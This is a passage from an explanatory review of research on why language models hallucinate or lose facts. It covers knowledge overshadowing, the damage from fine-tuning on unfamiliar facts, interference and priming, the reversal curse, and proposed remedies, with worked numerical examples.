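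*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a case in which thinking led to a wrong answer. The puzzle was Fibonacci's question about how fast a pair of rabbits multiplies, except that the pair was permanently infertile. A model without thinking correctly answered that the number of rabbits stays the same. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and gave the usual Fibonacci growth.

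The riddle study covers models from early 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, and without thinking, so it doesn't measure how current models perform in normal use. The results for o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that developers can largely remove the problem, but the result for Claude Opus 4.6 is a reason not to assume that general progress will remove it.

Whether these errors count as overfitting depends on which new examples the model is tested on. Text that starts like a famous riddle nearly always continues like that riddle, so a model that expects the usual answer will predict new web text well. Its held-out loss would probably look normal, so the studies do not establish overfitting in the strict sense. Fascendini and colleagues accept that looking for a trick may be a reasonable inference from such data, but reply that the models still fail to check whether the question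 contains one. Storing a riddle does seem to worsen performance on its altered version, but a developer would find this out only by testing the model on altered riddles.

### Frequent facts that displace rare ones

Familiar material can override a question even when the model has not memorised a particular text. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o about Schrödinger's cat, a physics thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box has a 50% chance of survival. In their version, the cat is already dead when it goes into the box. Given a short prompt, GPT-4o correctly put the chance of finding the cat alive at 0%. Given a longer prompt that still said the cat was dead but included more of the familiar description of the apparatus, it answered 50%.

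The researchers call this overshadowing. It can occur when two groups of training statements share most of their wording and one group is much larger. In one of their datasets, every question is about where an event happened. The answers are made up so that a model cannot already know them. Five statements about different events have the answer "Dubai", and one has the answer "Istanbul". If the trained model answers "Dubai" when asked about the Istanbul event, the larger group has overshadowed the smaller one.

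The researchers use a relative hallucination rate, R, which is narrower than the usual meaning of hallucination:

R = (how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question) ÷ (how often it gives the common answer to the common questions)

If a model says "Dubai" for 36% of Istanbul events and 90% of Dubai events, R is 0.36 ÷ 0.90, or 40%. A wrong answer other than "Dubai" does not count. The proposed law is that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each of three quantities while the other two stay fixed:

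- P, the relative popularity, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones.
- L, the relative length, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare case. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" rules out a politician, so Zhang and colleagues calculate L as 7. A model completed this sentence with the name of Kim Jong Un.
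- S is the number of parameters in the model.

For popularity, the formula is R = α log(P/P₀), where α and P₀ are constants that the researchers fit to the data. If R is 10% when Dubai statements outnumber Istanbul statements by 5 to 1, and 40% when the ratio is 50 to 1, then each tenfold increase in P adds 30 percentage points. The formula then gives 19% at 10 to 1 and 49% at 100 to 1. It can hold only over a limited range, because it gives a negative R at 2 to 1 and reaches 100% at 5,000 to 1.

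To test it, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, with popularity ratios from 2 to 1 up to 100 to 1. They then used the fitted lines to predict R for models fine-tuned on made-up facts in ordinary English. On average, the predictions were off by 8% of the actual rate. This is a good result for controlled data, but they acknowledge that they cannot measure popularity precisely in a real corpus.

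Some studies counted how often a fact appears in the training data, but the law also takes into account how often competing statements appear. In the datasets that Zhang and colleagues describe, the rare statement appears just as often at 5 to 1 as at 2 to 1, and only the number of competing statements changes. A fact can therefore become harder to recall because similar facts became more common. The researchers also prove an upper limit on the error for common statements, and this limit falls as those statements become more numerous. The proof fits their account but does not show that errors about rare statements must rise.

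Overshadowing is almost the opposite of overfitting. The tests use statements from the training data, so a model that had fitted every training example would correctly answer "Istanbul", and R would be zero. The model has instead learned the general pattern that events of this kind happen in Dubai, but not the exception. At 50 to 1, the pattern gives the right answer 98% of the time, and it would do as well on new text with the same mix. Stopping training earlier could make overshadowing worse by giving the model less time to learn the exception.

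### Do larger models hallucinate more?

The claim about model size is the most surprising part of the law, because larger models usually retain more facts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more strongly and merge rare statements into common ones. Lack of storage capacity does not explain the effect, because even the smallest model tested, with 160 million parameters, could store about 72 megabytes at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. That should be enough for all of the roughly 20 million tokens of artificial training text.

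The smaller and larger models also differ in ways other than size. The smaller models mostly come from one family, Pythia, while the larger ones include GPT-J, Mistral and Llama models, which differ in design. In the fine-tuning experiments, the Pythia models processed 16 examples per parameter update, while the GPT-J, Mistral and 7-billion-parameter Llama models processed one. Either difference could affect how well a model learns a rare statement.

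In tests on real facts, by contrast, larger models generally did better. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models from the Qwen3 family on PopQA, the collection of questions about mostly obscure subjects. Accuracy rose from 13.1% with 4 billion parameters to 16.3% with 8 billion and 19.4% with 14 billion. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that larger Gemma 3 models had stored more facts. However, Gottesman and colleagues found that size helped little with the rarest facts, at least in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

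These findings can all be true, because R leaves out most kinds of wrong answer. For example, on 100 questions about rare facts, a small model might get 10 right, give the overshadowing answer to 20 and give some other wrong answer to 70. A large model might get 30 right, give the overshadowing answer to 40 and give some other wrong answer to 30. The large model gives twice as many overshadowing answers, but its total number of wrong answers is lower, at 70 instead of 90. The law would then describe how the type of error changes with model size, without implying that larger models make more errors.

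*MedEinst* (2026) offers limited support for this reading. It tested models on medical cases that looked typical of one illness but contained subtle evidence against it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most accurate on ordinary cases but were also highly prone to diagnosing the illness that the case only resembled, with a reported rate of 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all the models, however, the study found no meaningful correlation between size and resistance to this error, so it does not confirm that the error becomes steadily more common as models get larger.

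### Correcting the answer or retraining the model

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no further training. Their method, CoDA, compares the model's predictions for the full prompt with its predictions when part of the prompt is hidden. It first hides one token at a time to find the part that the model is neglecting. It then scores each plausible next token, y, as follows:

score(y) = log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt with the neglected part hidden)

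When the researchers asked a Qwen model for a famous African researcher in machine learning, it named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Suppose the model gives Bengio a probability of 0.30 with the full prompt and 0.40 with "African" hidden, while an African researcher gets 0.10 and 0.01. Bengio scores log(0.30/0.40), or about −0.3, and the African researcher scores log(0.10/0.01), or about 2.3. The method picks the African researcher, whose name is ten times as probable when the prompt includes "African".

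CoDA raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 28.8% to 41.9% on a test that asks for well-known proverbs with an unusual last word, and from 8.5% to 26.8% on questions about passages in which the researchers had replaced the name that answers the question. On the researchers' own questions about when events happened, accuracy rose from 41.4% to 65.0%, while asking the model to reason step by step made almost no difference. Performance on ordinary knowledge tests stayed about the same. CoDA makes the model use more of the prompt, but it can't supply a fact the model never stored.

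Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, try to correct a model's stored knowledge. In their example, a corpus describes Brand A's shoes as red 1,000 times as often as it describes Brand B's as blue, so a model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. Their method, PretrainRL, lowers the probability of the common wrong answer while teaching the model the right one.

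To find common wrong answers, the researchers ask the model many questions of the same type and collect the answers it most often considers likely. They pair each correct answer with five of these wrong ones and use direct preference optimisation to train the model to raise the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. They combine this with ordinary next-token training, because preference training alone can succeed by making the wrong answer less likely without making the right one more likely. On PopQA, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 9.7% with preference training alone, but rose to 30.0% with ordinary training and to 37.7% with the combination. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 63.4% with the combination.

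The models behind these gains appear to have been trained on the same facts they were tested on, since the PopQA training set had about 13,000 questions, nearly the whole test. Ordinary training on the same data is therefore the more useful baseline, and pushing down the common wrong answers beat it by about 8 percentage points for the smallest model and 10 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The experiment does not show that the models hallucinate less about other rare facts. The smallest model also got worse at a set of hard reasoning tasks, where its score fell from 71.8% to 66.1%.

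Liu and colleagues believe that the models often contain a trace of the right answer before this training. When they asked a model what Yungay, a town in Peru, is the capital of, the correct answer, "Yungay Province", ranked 29th among its 50 most likely answers, with a probability of about 6 in 10³³. But a model could produce that answer by adding "Province" to the name in the question, without having learned anything about Yungay. Most of the improvement on PopQA came from ordinary training on the correct answers, which suggests that the models mainly needed to be trained on rare facts more often.

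## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Training a model on facts it lacks, as Liu and colleagues did with PopQA, is meant to fill gaps in its knowledge, but it can also damage what the model already knows. The handbook model, for example, came to place Aarhus in Norway. Researchers had also suspected a more general harm, that a model trained to give answers it has no basis for might start giving such answers everywhere. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a controlled experiment. Kaplan and colleagues and Dang and colleagues later adopted its measure of what a model knows.

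### Measuring what a model knows

Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model from 2023, and EntityQuestions, a collection of simple questions based on a public database of facts. They put each question to the base model with ten different prompts, each containing four sample questions and answers of the same kind. For each prompt, they recorded the model's top answer, which it writes by always choosing the most probable next token, and 16 answers drawn partly at random. That makes 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the facts into four categories:

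| Category | How the base model answered | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer right with all ten prompts | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Top answer right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Top answer never right, but at least one random answer right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
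| Unknown | No right answer in 170 attempts | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so the method can miss a correct answer worded differently. The researchers read 100 answers that did not match and found that 90 were wrong. They also tested the models on questions in the unknown category after fine-tuning them on other facts. No model answered more than 3.2% of these questions correctly, so the models can have known few of the facts.

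### What happens as the model learns new facts

The researchers then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, with different shares of unknown facts, and fine-tuned the model on each set for 50 epochs, after which it answered every training question correctly. The test questions were about other subjects, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pre-training. A fall in test accuracy therefore almost always meant that the model no longer gave answers it had known before fine-tuning.

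The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then declined as it learned the rest. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a formula to the results from every epoch of these runs:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known training examples that the model answers correctly, divided by the size of the whole training set. U is the same figure for unknown examples.

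If half the training examples are known and half unknown, and at the peak the model has learned 90% of the known ones and 10% of the unknown ones, then K is 0.45 and U is 0.05. The formula gives 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4, or 39.8%. After full training, K and U are both 0.5, and the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15, or 36.4%. The measured accuracies for this mixture were 43.0% and 38.8%. The formula's estimates are 2 or 3 points too low, but the fall it predicts, 3.4 points, is close to the measured fall of 4.2.

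The formula alone does not prove that unknown facts reduce accuracy, because U rises as training goes on, and longer training might itself be harmful. To separate the two effects, the researchers removed the unknown examples and trained on the remaining known ones. This made almost no difference to accuracy at the early peak. After 50 epochs, the models trained without unknown facts were clearly more accurate, and their accuracy had fallen very little from its own peak.

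The damage was greatest when the training set contained only unknown facts. These are the percentages of test questions that the model answered correctly:

| Test questions | Early stopping | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| Highly known | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Maybe known | 52.9 | 36.6 |
| Weakly known | 6.5 | 12.2 |
| Unknown | 0.6 | 3.2 |

The model lost 40 points on facts it had always got right before fine-tuning. It did slightly better on facts it had rarely got right, but not nearly enough to make up for the loss.

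A model trained only on maybe-known facts did better than one trained only on highly known facts. It scored 43.6% at its peak and 43.2% after full training, compared with 40.5% and 40.0% for the other model. The difference came mostly from maybe-known test questions, on which the two models scored 69.9% and 60.1% at their peaks. Training on facts that a model recalls unreliably seems to help it recall other such facts.

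Training on unknown facts could also lower accuracy on kinds of question absent from the training set. For example, training on unknown facts about where places are could lower accuracy on questions about who founded an organisation. Accuracy fell by at most 6 points on these absent kinds, compared with up to 14 on kinds that were present. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for, but their experiment did not test that explanation against others.

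### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the effect with newer models and then looked for its cause. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts from EntityQuestions. Accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set rose to 93% in the first epochs, as the model learned the question format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

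Fine-tuning on unknown facts could make a model less accurate on facts it already knew for at least three reasons. If the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer, any unknown facts should do similar damage. If it runs out of capacity, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind. If new facts interfere with similar old ones, the damage should depend on how much the new subjects resemble the old.

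To tell these apart, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each one is in. Some places had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and the training procedure were the same for both, and the model learned all the new facts in every run.

With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers it fell by 0 to 4 points, whether there were a thousand or a million of them. Replacing the country names in the answers with invented names or random labels made little difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with a million name-like places and by about 4 with a million identifiers.

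This result is hard to explain by a lack of capacity. Naming one of 250 countries takes about 8 bits, so a million answers take about 8 million bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could store over 5 billion bits. Pre-training has already used much of that capacity, but a shortage would also have affected the runs with identifiers.

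The evidence against a learned habit of guessing is weaker. The model learned a million answers it had no basis for and still recalled real places well, so learning such answers does not by itself damage old knowledge. But the model could have learned to guess only when it saw a strange identifier. The test also covered only places the model knew, so it could not show whether the model had become more likely to invent answers about unfamiliar ones. Gekhman and colleagues cite separate work in which models answered unfamiliar questions the way they had learned to answer unfamiliar training examples.

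A comparison of just two kinds of name leaves open whether the damage depends on the degree of resemblance. Kaplan and colleagues therefore made two intermediate kinds by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the base model's internal representations of each kind were to those of real cities, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 places of each kind:

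| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The damage rose with similarity at every step, which is strong evidence for interference. During training, the model's representations of real places shifted by about 5% as it learned the question format, and the shift grew to about 11% only if the new places had realistic names.

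### How Bergadena can change the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory. Each place x has a key, k_x, which is the list of numbers that represents the place inside the model. Each country y has an output vector, u_y. The memory W is a grid of numbers that adds up all the stored pairs, and it gives every country a score for every place:

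W = Σ u_f(x) k_xᵀ

score of country y for place x = u_yᵀ W k_x

Here f(x) is the country stored for place x, and the sum runs over all stored places. The model outputs the country with the highest score.

Because all the facts share one memory, a training step on a new place changes the scores of old places too. If the new place is n, its country is a and the old place is h, then

change in the score of y for h = η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_n, k_h⟩

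The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step, and ū is the average output vector weighted by the model's current predictions. Angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The last factor is the overlap between the two places' keys. If all keys have length 1, it is 1 when the two keys are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Suppose the model gives Italy a score of 5 and Greece a score of 3 as the country for Milan. Training on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece then raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 4. If the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, to 5.8, and the model now places Milan in Greece. If the new place were an identifier with an overlap of 0.1, Greece's score for Milan would rise only to 3.4, and the model would still place Milan in Italy.

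With many new facts, the small changes accumulate. Kaplan and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the probability that the model forgets an old fact:

P(forget h) ≈ g(m / (η √(S/d)))

In this rule, m is the right answer's lead over the closest alternative before fine-tuning, S is the sum of the squared overlaps with all the new facts, and d is the length of the keys. The function g is decreasing, so forgetting becomes more likely as S grows and less likely as m grows. This fits the results for maybe-known facts, which presumably have a smaller lead. Accuracy on them fell from 64% to 43% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

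The rule does not fit all the data if the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. With an average similarity of 0.45, a million identifiers give an S of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places give at most 10,000, which is the value if every overlap is 1. The rule then predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the name-like places caused a drop of 10.3. One possible reason is that all the model's representations share something that does not help distinguish places, so the raw similarity overstates the overlap. Kaplan and colleagues present their account as qualitative, and it also assumes that keys stay fixed during training, though they measured some movement.

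### When every fact of one kind is new

Dang and colleagues found that the mix of known and unknown facts within each kind of question matters more than the overall share of unknown facts. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. They first taught the model the biographies of 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of that group and tested it on the other half. In each variant, they replaced the questions about one attribute with questions about the 1,000 people the model had never seen.

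Accuracy on the replaced attribute roughly halved. For example, when all the birth years in the fine-tuning set were new to the model, its accuracy on birth years it had known fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other three attributes, which still had known examples in the training set, fell by at most about 3 points. Accuracy on real questions from EntityQuestions fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

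The damage was much smaller when the training set kept some known examples of the affected attribute alongside the same number of unknown ones. This is a problem for developers who try to filter out unknown facts, because a filter that misses a few unknown facts of an unusual kind may leave that kind with no known examples, which is the most harmful case.

Larger models were no less vulnerable. Qwen2.5-32B lost 74% of its accuracy on the affected attribute after a single epoch of fine-tuning. Using continued pre-training instead of fine-tuning to introduce the new material did not prevent the damage either, and the damage grew with the number of parameter updates.

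Dang and colleagues also measured how much attention the model paid to the person's name as it produced the answer. Attention to the name fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and accuracy fell with it. The model may have been relying more on the rest of the question, which is the same for everyone. The link between attention and accuracy is a correlation, since the researchers did not alter attention directly. In another experiment, the new facts appeared only in reasoning tasks, such as working out whether someone's birth year is odd. Outside the trained task, the errors spread most to simple factual questions, which shared more words with that task than other reasoning tasks did.

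### New facts that appear in the wrong place

New facts can also appear in answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on single short texts and checked what else changed. One text claims that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion. It also described sand and human skin as vermilion.

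The researchers call this priming. They made 1,320 texts, each built around one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods, and taught each text to a model in a separate run. To measure priming, they took unrelated sentence openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and compared the keyword's probability before and after:

priming score = average of (probability after learning ÷ probability before learning)

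The score is a ratio, so a high score does not always mean a wrong answer. A word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100, though the model will still almost never write it. Openings on a different theme showed much less priming.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its text before training. Priming usually followed when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and there was little priming above that level. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 training steps apart, were enough to produce this pattern.

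To test whether surprising keywords cause the priming, Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 texts that had caused the most priming. The new versions led up to the keyword through intermediate descriptions, which made it less surprising. This "stepping-stone" method cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Another method discarded the largest 8% of the parameter updates. In PaLM 2, it cut priming by a median of 96%, and the model still learned the text and predicted Wikipedia as well as before.

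Nobody has explained why discarding the largest updates works. One natural explanation is that a surprising text requires bigger changes to the model, which then affect its responses in other contexts. Priming rose with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

### Ways to protect old facts

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, it kept accuracy at 43.0% instead of 38.8% for the half-and-half training set, and at 37.5% instead of 25.8% for the set of unknown facts. It works because training ends before the model has learned most of the new facts, so it does not help a developer who wants to teach those facts. It also works only if the damage appears late. Dang and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about half its accuracy on the affected attribute after one epoch, perhaps because it had learned the test facts only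 shortly before.

Filtering removes unknown facts before training. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 did something similar when they aligned its fine-tuning examples with what the model already knew. Filtering is easy when each question asks for one fact, but harder with ordinary answers, which may contain many claims. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on 3,468 real prompts and answers. Its method, Recall Rewrite, splits each answer into claims and asks the base model five questions, twice each, about every claim that depends on knowledge. It counts a claim as known if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one. Another model then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

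Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on the rewritten answers and asked it for biographies of 500 people. The share of its claims that the evidence supported was 56.2%, up from 36.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. On a broader set of 500 subjects, the share rose from 76.6% to 84.2%. But the model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning. Supported claims in the biographies fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and the percentages imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, so much of the improvement came from making fewer claims. Refusals do not explain all the benefit of filtering, however, because an older filter, which removes claims the base model rates as improbable, raised the share to 45.1% with only 3 refusals and almost no loss of supported claims.

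Training on the base model's own answers did not help. The share of supported claims in the biographies was 34.0%, slightly lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. A base model's answers include made-up claims as well as facts it knows, so this method trains the model on both.

Developers can also keep the unknown questions and change the answers to "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues tested this, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions at early stopping and got 61.8% of those right. Across all the questions, it gave right answers to 36% and wrong answers to 22%, compared with 43% and 57% for the model that always answered. With further training, the model taught to say "I don't know" did not become less accurate on the questions it answered.

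Kaplan and colleagues compared several ways of restricting the training itself. These are results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training method | New facts learned | Known facts outside the training set still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
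| Ordinary fine-tuning without unknown facts | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers freezes the feed-forward layers, the other main part of the network, which earlier research had linked to storing facts. The model still learned the question format, but it learned almost none of the new facts. Tests of other restrictions confirmed that this protected the old facts, since accuracy on them fell whenever a restriction let the model learn more new facts. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention layers still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to limit training to a single type of attention matrix.

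Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while penalising other changes in its predictions. Kaplan and colleagues first train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and save a frozen copy as a "teacher". They then continue training on known and unknown facts together with this loss:

loss = ordinary prediction loss + λ × (difference between the teacher's predictions and the model's)

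The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, accuracy on old facts ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts.

Methods that limit changes to the parameters gave much less protection. Kaplan and colleagues argue that these methods restrict harmful and harmless changes alike, whereas self-distillation acts directly on the scores through which Bergadena affects Milan. In support of this explanation, a penalty on only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked nearly as well as the full version, while a penalty on 76 random tokens did not help.

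The benefit carried over to 15,000 examples of real instructions, but the evidence there is weaker. Ordinary fine-tuning ended 7.4 points below the highest accuracy on known facts reached in any run, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 points for attention-only training. However, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points relative to the base model, which is six of the test's 229 questions.

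KnownPatch, a method from Dang and colleagues, changes only the order of the training data, putting a small set of known facts after all the unknown ones. When known facts made up 5% of the data, this order recovered much of the accuracy that the model lost when trained on the same data in random order. At 20%, the model did nearly as well as one trained entirely on known facts. The method also helped with an attribute missing from the final set. The main results cover only facts the model already knew, so they do not show how many of the new ones it keeps.

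### Overfitting or forgetting?

Gekhman and colleagues describe the damage as a form of overfitting. Their curves fit the strict definition, since held-out accuracy falls while training accuracy keeps rising. Kaplan and colleagues call the same damage forgetting.

The runs without unknown facts suggest that forgetting causes the damage. In Kaplan and colleagues' version, the model answered 99.9% of its training questions correctly and still answered 95.8% of the held-out ones. If too close a fit were enough to cause the damage, held-out accuracy should have fallen here too. This model had only half as many training examples, and so fewer updates per epoch, but Gekhman and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed when they compared single categories. Accuracy fell half a point from its peak after 50 epochs on highly known facts, and 11.7 points after 50 epochs on unknown facts.

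Arbitrary facts did serious damage only when their subjects resembled ones that the model already knew. When the model learned a million random identifiers, each paired with an arbitrary country, it learned them perfectly and lost at most 4 points. This is evidence against the argument that the damage is overfitting because unknown facts, like the random labels in the image experiments, have to be stored separately.

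"Forgetting" can also be a misleading term, because a model may still store facts that it no longer produces. KnownPatch restored much of the accuracy on people who were not in the final set of known examples. That set did not include their birth years or universities, so the model must still have stored many of these facts and lost only the ability to produce them. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of the errors they study may be failures of recall, which Calderon and colleagues also found in much stronger models. However, Zucchet and colleagues saw signs that fine-tuning had corrupted the stored facts in their small models.

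Even when the training set leaves out unknown facts, fine-tuning can reduce accuracy on facts the model knows weakly. In Kaplan and colleagues' main model, accuracy on weakly known facts was about 15–17% before fine-tuning. It dropped to 4–5% when the model trained only on highly known facts, but stayed at about 14% when the training set also included unknown ones. The researchers suggest that training on highly known facts may make weakly known ones less accessible.

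## Training on a small specialised corpus

Developers usually train a model on specialised documents to teach it the facts in them, even though training on new facts can damage its existing knowledge. Facts in a small corpus are hard to learn because the corpus tends to state each one only once, so the model is trained on the same wording many times. It can end up reproducing the sentences perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about them.

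### Learning the text without the facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, demonstrated this with 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a date of birth, a university and an employer. A program wrote one biography per person, with one sentence for each attribute, always in the same order. The researchers trained models from scratch on all the biographies and then fine-tuned them on questions and answers for half of the people. They tested the models on questions about the other half, whose biographies the models had seen but whose questions they had not.

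During pre-training, the models learned to predict the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning, they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. They did best on birth dates, at 33%, probably because the date always came straight after the name. Larger models and longer training did not help. A model with 682 million parameters still failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

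Changing the training text did help:

| Biographies used in pre-training | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One version per person | 9.7% |
| Five versions in different wordings, same order | 41% |
| Five versions in the same wording, shuffled order | 70% |
| Five versions in different wordings, shuffled order | 96.6% |
| One version per person, with questions about half of the people mixed in | 86.6% |

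To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model was trained on one version of each person's biography, the classifier for employer was right only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding sentences, as if it had learned that someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta. Those cues are missing from a question that gives only the person's name. When the model was trained on five reworded and shuffled versions, it linked the attributes to the person's name, and the classifiers could identify all six almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them.

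This failure resembles overfitting, since the model fits its training text but fails when the same facts appear in a new form. But the result was the same however long pre-training lasted, so stopping sooner would not have fixed it.

Some facts may need less rewriting if the model has learned similar ones well. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, though their biographies had not changed. A pre-trained model has already seen many people who are written about often, so it may learn better from a single biography than these models did. But the benefit depends on similarity. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead of celebrity biographies did not help, and a company's expense rules may not resemble anything the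 model has learned well.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Varying the wording of a fact does not teach a model to recall it in both directions if every version mentions its two halves in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The set had 30 facts, each in 30 wordings, and the description always came before the name. The model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given a description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when given a name.

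In a second set of facts, the name always came before the description. The model completed these correctly 50% of the time in the trained order and never in reverse. Given a description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. A model fine-tuned on "The data protection officer is Ines Okoro" might therefore name the officer correctly but invent a job when asked who Okoro is.

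Berglund and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction is the cause. Training on "A is B" adjusts the model to predict B after A, but does not require it to predict A after B. The model can easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so it does not lack the logic.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not check how often the training data stated each fact in each order. GPT-4 may also have declined some questions because it was trained to protect privacy, though Llama base models, which have no such training, showed the same pattern.

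Later work has found ways to reduce the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and reported much better performance on reversed questions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models from scratch on artificial networks of related facts and found that the models could infer some reverse facts that were not in their training data. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the fine-tuning data of a 1-billion-parameter model and raised its success rate on reversals from nearly zero to 50%.

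These remedies may teach the model each direction of a fact separately, rather than one fact it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models trained with objectives that fix reversal failures and found signs that they store the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries. The fix worked only if training explicitly required the model to predict the entity that normally comes first.

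Reasoning helps somewhat. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), models learned to propose candidate answers and check what they had stored about each, which turns one reverse question into several forward ones. Strict reversals remained difficult, and putting the facts in the prompt worked best.

Calderon and colleagues' results for GPT-5 showed that the gap is now small for widely covered facts. Such facts usually appear in both orders, but a fact in a small corpus may appear in only one.

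### What repetition does to held-out loss

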